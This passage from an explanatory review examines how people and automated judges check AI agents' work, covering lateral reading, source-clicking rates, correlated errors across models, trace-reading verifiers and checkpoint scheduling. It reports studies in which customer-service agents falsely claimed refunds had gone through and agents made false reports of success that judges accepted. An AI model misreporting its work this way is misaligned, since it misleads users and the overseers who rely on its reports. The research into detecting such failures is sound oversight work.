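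Searching doesn't always have this effect on misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the internet; the average score fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic can't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues' fourth study was also about COVID-19. But the people in the YouTube study seem to have doubted the videos from the start, and they may have searched for reasons to reject them.

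### What this means for prices and opening hours

The figures for false news are a poor guide to how well people can check a ticket price. A zoo sets its ticket prices and usually publishes them, so a single page can be enough to check one. A breaking news story has no equivalent page, and reputable outlets may not have covered it yet. Few people try to spread false ticket prices. The SUV experiment is a closer comparison, and nearly everyone in it found the right figures with the search engine.

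Searches for prices and opening hours can return wrong information. A local business directory may list last year's hours, and a zoo's own website may be out of date or omit a holiday closure.

The finding about pasted headlines probably also applies to checking an agent's answer. Suppose the agent says an adult zoo ticket costs $17, when the real weekend price is $22. A search for "zoo adult ticket $17" favors pages that contain that number, including the blog where the agent found it. A search for the zoo's name and "ticket prices" leaves out the agent's answer, so it is less likely to return pages that repeat the mistake. Many search engines now display an AI-written summary above the links, and a user who reads only the summary has not seen the zoo's price list.

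### Lateral reading, step by step

Professional fact-checkers leave a site to see what other sources say about it, which helps with both bad sources and bad queries. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students often trusted a site because of features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking logo.

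The fact-checkers quickly left an unfamiliar site and opened new browser tabs to look it up in other sources, a practice called lateral reading. They read the original page closely only after that. According to Kappan, they read less than the others but learned more, often in a fraction of the time. Fact-checkers also tend to look through a whole list of search results before opening one, which is called click restraint.

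The sample was small, and the fact-checkers evaluated websites for a living. But according to *Lateral reading* (2021), an article about teaching these strategies in an online college course, earlier classroom lessons had made students from middle school to college better at evaluating sources.

An agent's trace encourages the opposite habit. Its screenshots, complete with logos and layouts, invite the user to judge each page by its appearance. In the zoo example, the agent took its ticket prices from a travel blog and recommended day tickets for $224 over a $230 annual pass. The parent could check this answer by reading laterally:

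1. Find the page in the trace where the agent got the $17 adult price. It is a travel blog that the parent doesn't know.
2. Leave the blog without studying it. A neat table of prices wouldn't show that the prices are current.
3. Open a new tab and search for the zoo's name and "ticket prices", leaving out the $17.
4. Look through the results before opening any. They might include the zoo's own site, a ticket reseller and two more blogs. The zoo sets the price, so its site is the best choice.
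5. Select a Saturday, because the family goes on weekends. The price is $22 for an adult and $14 for a child, so four visits cost $288.
6. Return to the blog and look for a date. The post is three years old, which explains the difference.

The parent now knows that the pass saves $58 and why the agent was wrong. Knowing why makes it easier to redirect the agent, because the parent can tell it to use the zoo's website for every price instead of correcting only one number.

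The parent can check a price with the zoo directly, without having to judge whether the blog is trustworthy. Other results have no official source. If an agent recommends a roofing company because a review site ranks it first, the user needs to find out who runs the site and whether roofing companies pay to be on it. The site itself probably isn't the best place to learn this.

### How often people open the sources

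Many AI products now link to their sources so that users don't have to search, but people in experiments usually don't follow the links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in earlier studies clicked on sources between 10% and 28% of the time, and only about 7% of the time for some health questions. Participants know that someone is watching, so the rates in everyday use could well be lower.

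Links can affect people who don't click on them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones, although participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues point out that the researchers chose high-quality sources, so a trustworthy name may have mattered more than the page's content. An agent that cites a blog with a respectable name could gain undeserved trust in the same way.

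Warren and colleagues tested what happens when the evidence is easier to reach. They showed 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict on whether the claim was true. Half the verdicts were wrong. In the same window, participants could click to open two documents that the AI had used. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The researchers suggest that having the documents in the same window saved effort, although people may also have taken a fact-checking task more seriously than an ordinary question.

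Participants still used 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts and declined to use 27% of the right ones. The 27% isn't strictly a false-alarm rate, because some people may have wanted more information without thinking that the AI was wrong. Opening a source doesn't guarantee that a person will spot an error. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged documents by weak signs of quality, such as whether they contained statistics.

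When sources are given only as links, if a quarter of users open one and those users reject 64% of wrong answers, opening sources would catch about 16% of the errors. This rough estimate combines numbers from different studies and leaves out errors that users would find in other ways. But if it is roughly right, getting more people to look at the evidence could help more than improving the evidence itself.

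Participants who trusted the AI more used the documents less. The correlation was weak (−0.29) but worrying for products that people generally trust, because the users who most need to check are the least likely to do so.

### Doubtful figures in red

Software can also prompt people to check a particular answer. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people compare SUVs using an AI tool that could highlight doubtful measurements. A language model writes text in small pieces and calculates a probability for each one. The tool marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or lower. In one version, it also marked the other measurements in green.

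On the task where the AI was likely to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% with red and green. Highlighting helped mainly by getting people to ask the AI again. Among those who first asked the AI to make the whole comparison, 15 of 31 people with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

The experiment favored highlighting in one respect. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query in that task except the first, so anyone who asked again was very likely to get the right answer, whereas a real agent could repeat its mistake. Even with this advantage, more than 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

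Highlighting also depends on the model giving its errors a low probability. GPT-3, the 2020-era model in this experiment, did so on the chosen task. But if an agent correctly copies a price of $17 from an old blog, there is no reason to expect it to give that number a low probability, so the price would not turn red.

### "I'm not sure" and what people do next

A simpler way to prompt users to check an answer is for the AI to express doubt. Warren and colleagues cite *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) as evidence that such phrases can reduce overreliance. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, a 2026 paper from the information systems conference AMCIS, Asisof, Sou and Nißen studied what people do after reading these phrases, using an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that the phrases motivate users to verify an agent's answer, and they also report positive effects on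 the user's experience.

People who checked by reading the agent's explanation reported less trust in the agent and less reliance on it than people who checked the sources of the information. But they found the process more seamless, presumably because they didn't have to leave the conversation.

This result need not conflict with that of Si and colleagues, whose participants followed ChatGPT's explanations even when they were wrong, because the two studies measured different things. Si and colleagues knew which explanations were wrong and counted how many people accepted them. Trust and reliance are good only when the answer is right. People who opened a source and found that it confirmed a correct answer would have good reason to trust the agent more. Lower trust among people who read explanations could mean that they noticed flaws, or that the explanations left them unsure about correct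 answers.

If participants chose how to check, the difference could also reflect the kind of person who prefers each method. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI less used the documents more and its explanations less. Asisof and colleagues found the reverse.

Asisof and colleagues also consider the user's own expertise important for checking efficiently and avoiding overreliance. In the coding experiment, knowledge of Python seemed to help, but experience with AI agents did not.

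## Asking a second AI system: when agreement is weak evidence

Users can ask a different AI system the same question instead of searching for the answer themselves. Nine of the 12 blind spreadsheet users described earlier gave one system's output to another. If the two systems disagree, at least one is wrong and the user knows to look further. Most users will probably stop checking if the systems agree, so the value of the check depends on how often two systems agree on a wrong answer.

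### What agreement is worth

Suppose two systems each get 20% of a user's questions wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, since 20% of 20% is 4%. If they tend to struggle with the same questions, the figure might be 12%. Out of 100 questions, this gives:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
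| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 6 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2 | 6 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 78 (7.7%) |

The systems are equally accurate in both columns. When their errors are correlated, they agree more often, but an agreed answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong as when their errors are independent. An agreed answer is still more reliable than an unchecked one, which would be wrong 20% of the time. By giving a different answer, the second system exposes 18 of the first system's 20 errors when errors are independent and 14 when they are correlated. A system that always repeated the first one's answer would expose none.

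Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the overlap from the correlation between the two systems' errors, $\rho$, which is 0 when the errors are independent. If the systems are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, both are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With both error rates at 0.2, this is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$, so the 12% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

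### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For the third, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared a sample of those ratings with their own.

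On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so two wrong answers picked at random would match 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. A ticket price has no fixed list of options, so two systems that misread it in unrelated ways would rarely arrive at the same number. If they agree on a wrong price, the mistake probably has a common cause.

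Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic design or a similar size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from faulty tests, because if a question's official answer is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Still, a user who picks the two best models may not be picking two independent ones. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

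Newer models still share many errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found average error correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The averages were almost the same for pairs of models from different providers. At these levels, about 7% of the agreed answers in the example above would be wrong. Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs.

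Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used 15 models with downloadable weights and estimated from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. The second model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

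Asking more models doesn't help as much as one might expect. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent models. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of these errors are debatable.

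In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal test questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on a wrong answer to only six of 198 questions, and the researchers considered two of those six not to be real errors. The other four each came from a shared convention or habit. In one, all the models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Similarly, in the zoo example, two agents that both opened the booking calendar on a Tuesday would agree on the wrong price.

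It may also be possible to choose models that are more independent of each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how similarly two models produce text by measuring how well a compression program could shrink their responses together. Across 38 models, less similar pairs tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five chosen for low similarity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote. Few users could run such a test, but a company that sells a checking service could.

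A second person may be a more independent source than a second AI system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when three older AI models forecast events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### How a check loses its independence

Two unrelated models can make the same mistake if they read the same faulty page. The news site razomua.media reports that Google's AI-written summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's former home became a museum. The correct year was 1986. Two of the three pages the summary cited had no such date, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave two contradictory years. A second system that consulted the same article could easily have picked the wrong year too. Users can guard against this by comparing the pages behind each answer, since two answers that rest on the same travel blog amount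 to only one source.

A user may also turn to a search engine to get away from AI and then read the AI summary at the top of the results. The best recent measurement of these summaries is a test of Google's AI Overviews that the AI company Oumi ran for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi used 4,326 searches and found that 85% of the summaries were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. It tested Gemini 2 in October and Gemini 3 in February 2026, so the current figure may be higher. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written by OpenAI.

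The summaries became harder to check as they became more accurate. With Gemini 3, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them, up from 37% with Gemini 2. So a user who opened the links would often be unable to confirm a correct answer.

The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Google objected to Oumi's use of one AI model to grade another on an old test with errors in its answer key. A grader that shared Gemini's mistakes would tend to mark them correct and make the summaries look too accurate, while a faulty answer key would tend to make them look less accurate by counting some correct summaries as wrong. Google also said that the questions were unlike real searches. The study didn't compare the summaries with ordinary search results, so it can't show whether people would do better by scrolling past the summaries.

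Finally, a check is less independent if the user pastes in the agent's answer and asks whether it is right, because the agent's wording can sway the second model. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that sometimes told customers a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. Models that judged these conversations rated the task about 0.3 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used confident phrases such as "successfully", whether or not it had done the work.

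Models still had trouble identifying false claims of success when the agent's closing message was hidden. Advani tested five models with several sets of instructions and measured how well they ranked false claims of success above real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65. Giving the second system only the original question is still safer, for the same reason that a search for the zoo's ticket prices should leave out the agent's $17, but this alone doesn't make the second system a good judge.

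### Judges that read the trace

Software can also have a second language model, called an automated judge, read the trace and decide whether the agent did the task. Developers mainly use judges to score and train agents, but a judge could also check each result before the user sees it, or prompt the user to look at doubtful results.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and an AI judge called WebJudge that agreed with people about 85% of the time. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared 12 AI judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it passed had failed. Most of the judges saw the agent's reasoning and actions but only the final page. The agents also failed often, and with a better agent, a smaller share of the runs these judges passed would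 be failures.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer judges on 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the labels 89.7% of the time. It accepted 11% of the failed runs and rejected 9% of the successful ones.

Opus 4.8 was less accurate on difficult runs than its average suggests. The researchers put 284 of these runs, mostly ones that had divided the human annotators, into a separate set. Many were failures that looked like completed tasks. On this set, Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, no better than a judge that rejected everything, and it accepted 30% of the failures. The published percentages imply that about 60 of its 64 false acceptances in the whole benchmark were in this set. The judge therefore tends to miss the failures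 that people also find hard to catch, although some of the overlap may come from how the researchers chose the set.

Judges also rely heavily on what the agent wrote. In the standard test, they received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Changing the selection of screenshots changed 5% to 7% of the verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge did, while removing the text changed 22.7%. In two-thirds of all errors across the 27 judges, the judge accepted an unfinished task.

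A vote among the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to fail on the same runs.

Not all judges are lenient. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the strictest of four judges passed only two of 56 runs that people had marked as failures. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a study of phone agents, the judge and the human annotators disagreed about 148 requirements. The judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69.

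### Judges that get better evidence

The choice of evidence can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared Microsoft's Universal Verifier with two older judges on two sets of web runs, of 140 and 106 runs. Each cell below gives the figure for the larger set, then the smaller.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Evidence |
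| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager's judge | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | Up to 30 screenshots and the final answer |
| WebJudge | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | Up to five relevant screenshots and all actions |
| Universal Verifier | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | The most relevant screenshots for each requirement, all actions and the final answer |

The Universal Verifier first lists the task's requirements, without looking at the run, and then finds the screenshots that are relevant to each one. It also scores the run with and without the screenshots, to catch claims that the images don't support. It used a newer model than the other two judges, which accounts for part of the difference. When the researchers gave WebJudge the same model, it accepted 7% and 26% of the failed runs but also rejected 57% and 29% of the successful ones.

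A verifier like this would still lead users to make many unnecessary checks. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results and 80% are right. At the verifier's rates on the smaller set, it would accept 552 right results and 16 wrong ones, so fewer than 3% of the accepted results would be wrong. But it would also reject 432 results, 248 of which were right.

The judges discussed so far read a record of the run. The judge in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can inspect the computer afterwards by opening files, querying databases and taking new screenshots. It also separates attested evidence, such as the contents of a saved file, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's report that it saved the file. The judge can use an assertion to decide where to look, but not as proof that the agent met a requirement.

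In three test environments, VeriCUA accepted 5% to 14% of the failed runs, compared with 15% to 28% for a judge that only read the record. It rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. The judges and the agents all ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the improvement came from evidence that the agent hadn't written, not from using a different model. VeriCUA also gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of the runs, which would leave those for the user.

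This approach works best when the task changes something on the computer. A saved file can show whether the agent entered $17 in a spreadsheet, but not whether the zoo still charges $17. For that, the judge would have to check the zoo's price list, as a careful user would. A customer's software also can't check an online shop's database to see whether an order went through.

### Cheap, tireless and sometimes wrong

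The main argument for automated checking is that it can cover every run, because an AI judge doesn't get tired or bored. It is also cheap for an individual. Judging the 1,019 runs in *OSReward* with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or roughly ten cents each, at May 2026 prices. That is too expensive for training, which needs millions of judgments, but very little compared with the four minutes of a person's time that each answer took in the third Magentic-UI study.

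The main objection is that judges share errors with the agents they check and with the people they are supposed to help. If their misses were independent, a user who misses 46% of an agent's errors, as in that study, and a judge that misses 11% would together miss about 5%. If the user missed everything the judge missed, they would together miss 11%, and the user's check would add nothing. The results on difficult runs suggest that the actual figure is between these two. The user may also check less carefully after seeing that the judge has approved the result, as the green check marks in Magentic-UI may have encouraged people to do.

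Accuracy figures for judges are only as reliable as the human labels used to calculate them. Two experts who labelled the same runs for AgentRewardBench agreed 89.3% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students who reviewed phone runs agreed 88.4% of the time. A judge that matches the labels about 90% of the time may therefore be close to the limit of what these labels can measure.

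Some of an AI judge's apparent mistakes are probably agent errors that people missed. Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators label runs and then showed them the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether the task had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. The researchers think the verifier had found failures the annotators had overlooked. But the annotators had seen its verdict before they judged again, so some may simply have deferred to it.

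The same researchers reviewed 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and judged eight of them failures. They applied their own guidelines for success, so some of the eight may be disagreements about what the user wanted rather than errors the experts missed.

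## When to ask the user to check: a model of confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing

Most of the checks described so far come after the agent has finished, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the rest of the work. Checking more often stops mistakes sooner, but each check interrupts the user. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where to place checks to minimize the time needed to finish a task correctly. In their test with simulated agents, the resulting schedule was about 14% faster than a single check at the end. But they assume that users recognize every error they look at, and people in the earlier studies often didn't.

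### Forty runs by three agents

The researchers first tried nine agent products and found that the agents rarely asked users whether the work so far was correct. Some paused, but usually because they needed something, such as a password. Operator asked for confirmation before risky actions rather than at the points where an error would be easiest to fix.

Eight people then did five tasks each with Manus, ChatGPT agent or the browser agent Browser Use. They filled a grocery cart, edited an advertisement, planned travel, turned invoices into a spreadsheet and had the agent play the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of their first task, but only the end result of the other four. They mostly dealt with errors in the same four stages:

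1. **Confirmation:** The user judges whether the work so far is right.
2. **Diagnosis:** If it isn't, the user goes through the steps in order to find the first mistake.
3. **Correction:** The user tells the agent what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. **Redo:** The agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

All 40 runs reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. Participants missed an existing error in five runs. If every run had an error and these were the five that stopped at confirmation, participants detected 88% of the errors. That is far above the 54% in the third Magentic-UI study, but some results here were obviously wrong. The edited images, for instance, were very far from what the user had requested.

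Other errors were easier to miss. In one case the trace described the agent's action incorrectly. The text and the screenshot had different dates, July 4th and July 9th, and a user could find this only by comparing the two. The shopping agent also reported adding groceries that weren't in the cart at the end.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One found the result so far from the request that the whole run had been a waste of time. Six said that being able to interrupt the agent didn't solve the problem, because they still didn't know when to look.

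### How errors accumulate

Zhou and colleagues treat a task as a sequence of steps, each with its own chance of success. One wrong step makes everything after it wrong until the user has it corrected. If every step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a run is still correct after $n$ steps is $p^n$. With a 95% success rate per step, the chance after 20 steps is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

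so almost two-thirds of runs would contain an error by then.

After each step, the software can let the agent continue or ask the user to check. If the user finds nothing wrong, the model counts every step up to that point as correct. If the user finds an error, they diagnose it by searching only the steps after the last confirmed one.

### The expected time, term by term

Let $T[i,j]$ be the expected time to finish the task when the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. The paper's formula allows different times for every step. If each kind of work always takes the same time, it becomes

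$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P(i,j)\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q(i,m)\Big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\Big]$$

The parts have these meanings:

- $t_{\text{confirm}}$ is the time the user takes to make the check, whether or not there is an error.
- $P(i,j)$ is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right. $V(j)$ is the expected time to finish from step $j$ with the best choice of later checks.
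- $Q(i,m)$ is the chance that step $m$ is the first wrong one. The sum covers each place where the first error could be.
- $(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}}$ is the time the user takes to look at each step from the last confirmed one up to the error.
- $t_{\text{correct}}$ is the time the user takes to explain the mistake.
- $(j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}}$ is the time the agent takes to repeat the faulty step and all the steps after it.
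- $V(m-1)$ is the expected time to finish from the last correct step. It allows for the possibility that the agent fails again.

For example, suppose the user has confirmed step 2, checks again after step 6 and finds something wrong. If the first error is in step 4, the user looks at steps 3 and 4, explains the mistake, and waits while the agent repeats steps 4, 5 and 6. The user now knows that step 3 was right, so the calculation continues from step 3.

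The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. The researchers also drop the correction time, $t_{\text{correct}}$, when they look for the best schedule, because a step with success probability $p$ needs $(1-p)/p$ corrections on average, however often the user checks.

### Working back from the last step

The best place for a check depends on how long the rest of the task will take. The algorithm therefore uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, where the user always checks. At each step, it calculates the expected time for every possible next check, keeps the shortest, and uses that time in the calculation for the previous step.

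The paper's example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. When only step 5 remains, the user makes one check. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong, which costs one unit for diagnosis and one for redoing it, and then the user is back in the same position. The expected time $T$ therefore satisfies

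$$T = 1 + 0.15\,(2 + T)$$

which gives $T = 1.3/0.85$, or about 1.53.

When steps 4 and 5 remain, the user could check after each step or only after step 5. For a single check after step 5, the equation is

$$T = 1 + 0.15\,(3 + T) + 0.1275\,(3 + 1.53)$$

The 0.15 is the chance that step 4 is wrong, in which case the user inspects one step and the agent redoes two. The 0.1275 is the chance that step 4 is right and step 5 wrong, in which case the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes one. The answer is about 2.39 units, compared with 3.06 for checking after each step, so the algorithm skips the check after step 4. Continuing backwards gives the full schedule:

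| Next step to run | Best next check | Expected time to finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 2 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 1 | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The paper gives these same checkpoints for runs starting at steps 1, 2 and 3. If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The user checks after step 3 only if the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong.

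With the same numbers, checking after every step would take 8.96 units and checking only at the end would take 9.68. An early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are unreliable, but one check can cover the three more reliable steps.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, most of whom used language models at least weekly. A real agent's speed and mistakes vary from run to run, so the researchers built a simulated one with fixed timings and errors copied from real failures. In the shopping task, for example, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers set the success rate per step at 87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for Overcooked.

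Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. The two runs had different content but an error in the same place. Each participant also had one run without an error, so that they wouldn't always expect to find one.

| Task | Time saved by intermediate checks |
| --- | --- |
| Shopping | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 15.64% |
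| All tasks | 13.54% |

Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. Participants spent more time on confirmation, but 17% less on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing. Nearly all the benefit came when the error was early, in which case the checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error was in the middle and added 4.5% when it was late, because little work was left to save.

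Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. In the survey, 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the flow of the task, and 63% agreed that the checks lowered their mental burden, though the researchers didn't use a standard workload scale. While 81% thought the checks reduced errors, the researchers don't report how many errors people missed or how many tasks they finished correctly. The experiment is evidence that intermediate checks save time and that people like them, but not that they help people catch more errors.

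The comparison favored frequent checks because it used runs with an error. In a run without one, every extra check adds time. If the checks saved 36 seconds in a run with an error and added 10 seconds to a run without one, they would save time overall only when more than about 22% of runs contained an error.

Participants spent about 78% of the experiment waiting while the agent worked. At home, a user might do something else until the agent finished. That user may care less about a shorter run than about the number of interruptions, which the formula doesn't include.

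### Fewer checks for better agents

Zhou and colleagues had in mind agents that were much less reliable than today's. They cite success rates of around 30% on tasks with many steps, which is roughly what an agent would achieve on ten-step tasks if it got each step right 90% of the time. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a 93.5% success rate on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of the OSWorld benchmark. If the updated tasks take about 30 steps, as in the original, that works out to roughly 99.8% per step.

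In the researchers' simulations, the best schedule has fewer checks as agents become more reliable. For a 16-step task, it has a check after almost every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only a final check if each step succeeds 99% of the time. So at that reliability, the model's best schedule for short tasks is the single final check that participants disliked.

Long tasks are different. When errors are rare, an error falls on average about halfway between two checks, and the best number of steps between checks is approximately

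$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,t_{\text{confirm}}}{q\,(t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{redo}})}}$$

where $q$ is the chance of an error at each step. Because of the square root, making errors four times rarer only doubles the distance between checks.

Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take roughly 318 tool calls each. If every call is a step and all steps are equally reliable, each step succeeds about 99.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' simulations used ten seconds for confirmation, three for diagnosing a step and ten for redoing one. With these times, the approximation gives a check about every 24 steps, or 13 in a typical task. The real number of checks would probably be lower, because most people would need more than ten seconds to confirm 24 steps.

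The number of checks seems to matter more than their position. The researchers compared their calculated schedule with random checks in 5,000 simulated runs per setting. Too few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and too many wasted the user's time. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than random checks at the best frequency. Designers could therefore get much of the benefit by spacing checks reasonably, without knowing the precise success rate of every step.

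The position of checks matters more when some steps are much riskier than others. In another simulation, four steps in the middle of the task succeeded only 75% of the time, and the best schedule had more checks around them. A developer needs to know which steps are risky to schedule checks this way, and users may not be able to judge. Many participants thought shopping was trivial and expected few checks, although the shopping agent had the lowest success rate per step.

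The formula also leaves out how much harm a wrong result does. It gives a wrong item in a shopping cart and an email to the wrong person the same weight if they take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the calculation, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how reliable the agent is.

### What happens when the user misses the error

In the model, a user who inspects a wrong state always recognizes that it is wrong. This isn't quite true, since users missed five errors in the researchers' first study, and the assumption is even less accurate for errors that don't appear in the trace.

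To confirm a step, the user compares the screenshot with the agent's list of actions. In the zoo example, the outdated $17 ticket price would pass this check because the agent copied it correctly. More checks of this kind would take more of the user's time without revealing that the price is outdated.

A study of failed runs suggests that the trace could often help users find errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to read the complete records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, which a careful user could in principle have found. In the other 28%, a user would have needed an outside source or their own knowledge.

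A lower detection rate makes each check less valuable. The user spends the same time on it but stops fewer errors, so the agent redoes more work later. When users miss an error, they also approve the work that contains it. In the five-step example, the first two steps have a 49% chance of both being right. If users detect 54% of errors and raise no false alarms, about a third of the runs that pass the first check already contain an error.

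That approval can mislead the user. If something looks wrong at the next check, the user starts looking after the last confirmed step, which is already past the actual mistake. They may blame a later step that only passed the error on, and have the agent redo work that will come out wrong again.

A further check can catch a missed error if it gives the user a fresh chance to see it. If the user had a 54% chance of catching an error at each of two independent checks, they would catch 79% of errors overall. For example, someone who overlooks a wrong item when the agent adds it may notice it in the finished cart. But if the second check shows the same screenshot and misleading description, the user will probably miss the error again. A low detection rate therefore calls for more checks if the later ones offer different evidence, and fewer if they don't.

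Missed errors also make completion time a misleading measure of success. In the one-step calculation above, a user who catches every error takes 1.53 units on average. A user who catches only 54% of errors takes 1.26, because they accept some wrong results instead of having the agent redo them. This user would look more efficient in an experiment that measured only time, but about 7.5% of their finished tasks are wrong.

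For the same reason, one result of the experiment with 48 people is hard to interpret. Each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end. The researchers attribute this to participants having fewer steps to consider each time, which could also make errors easier to spot. But people who have to confirm repeatedly might also become careless, and it's impossible to tell from the times alone whether they were checking more easily or less carefully.

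### Which answers to review

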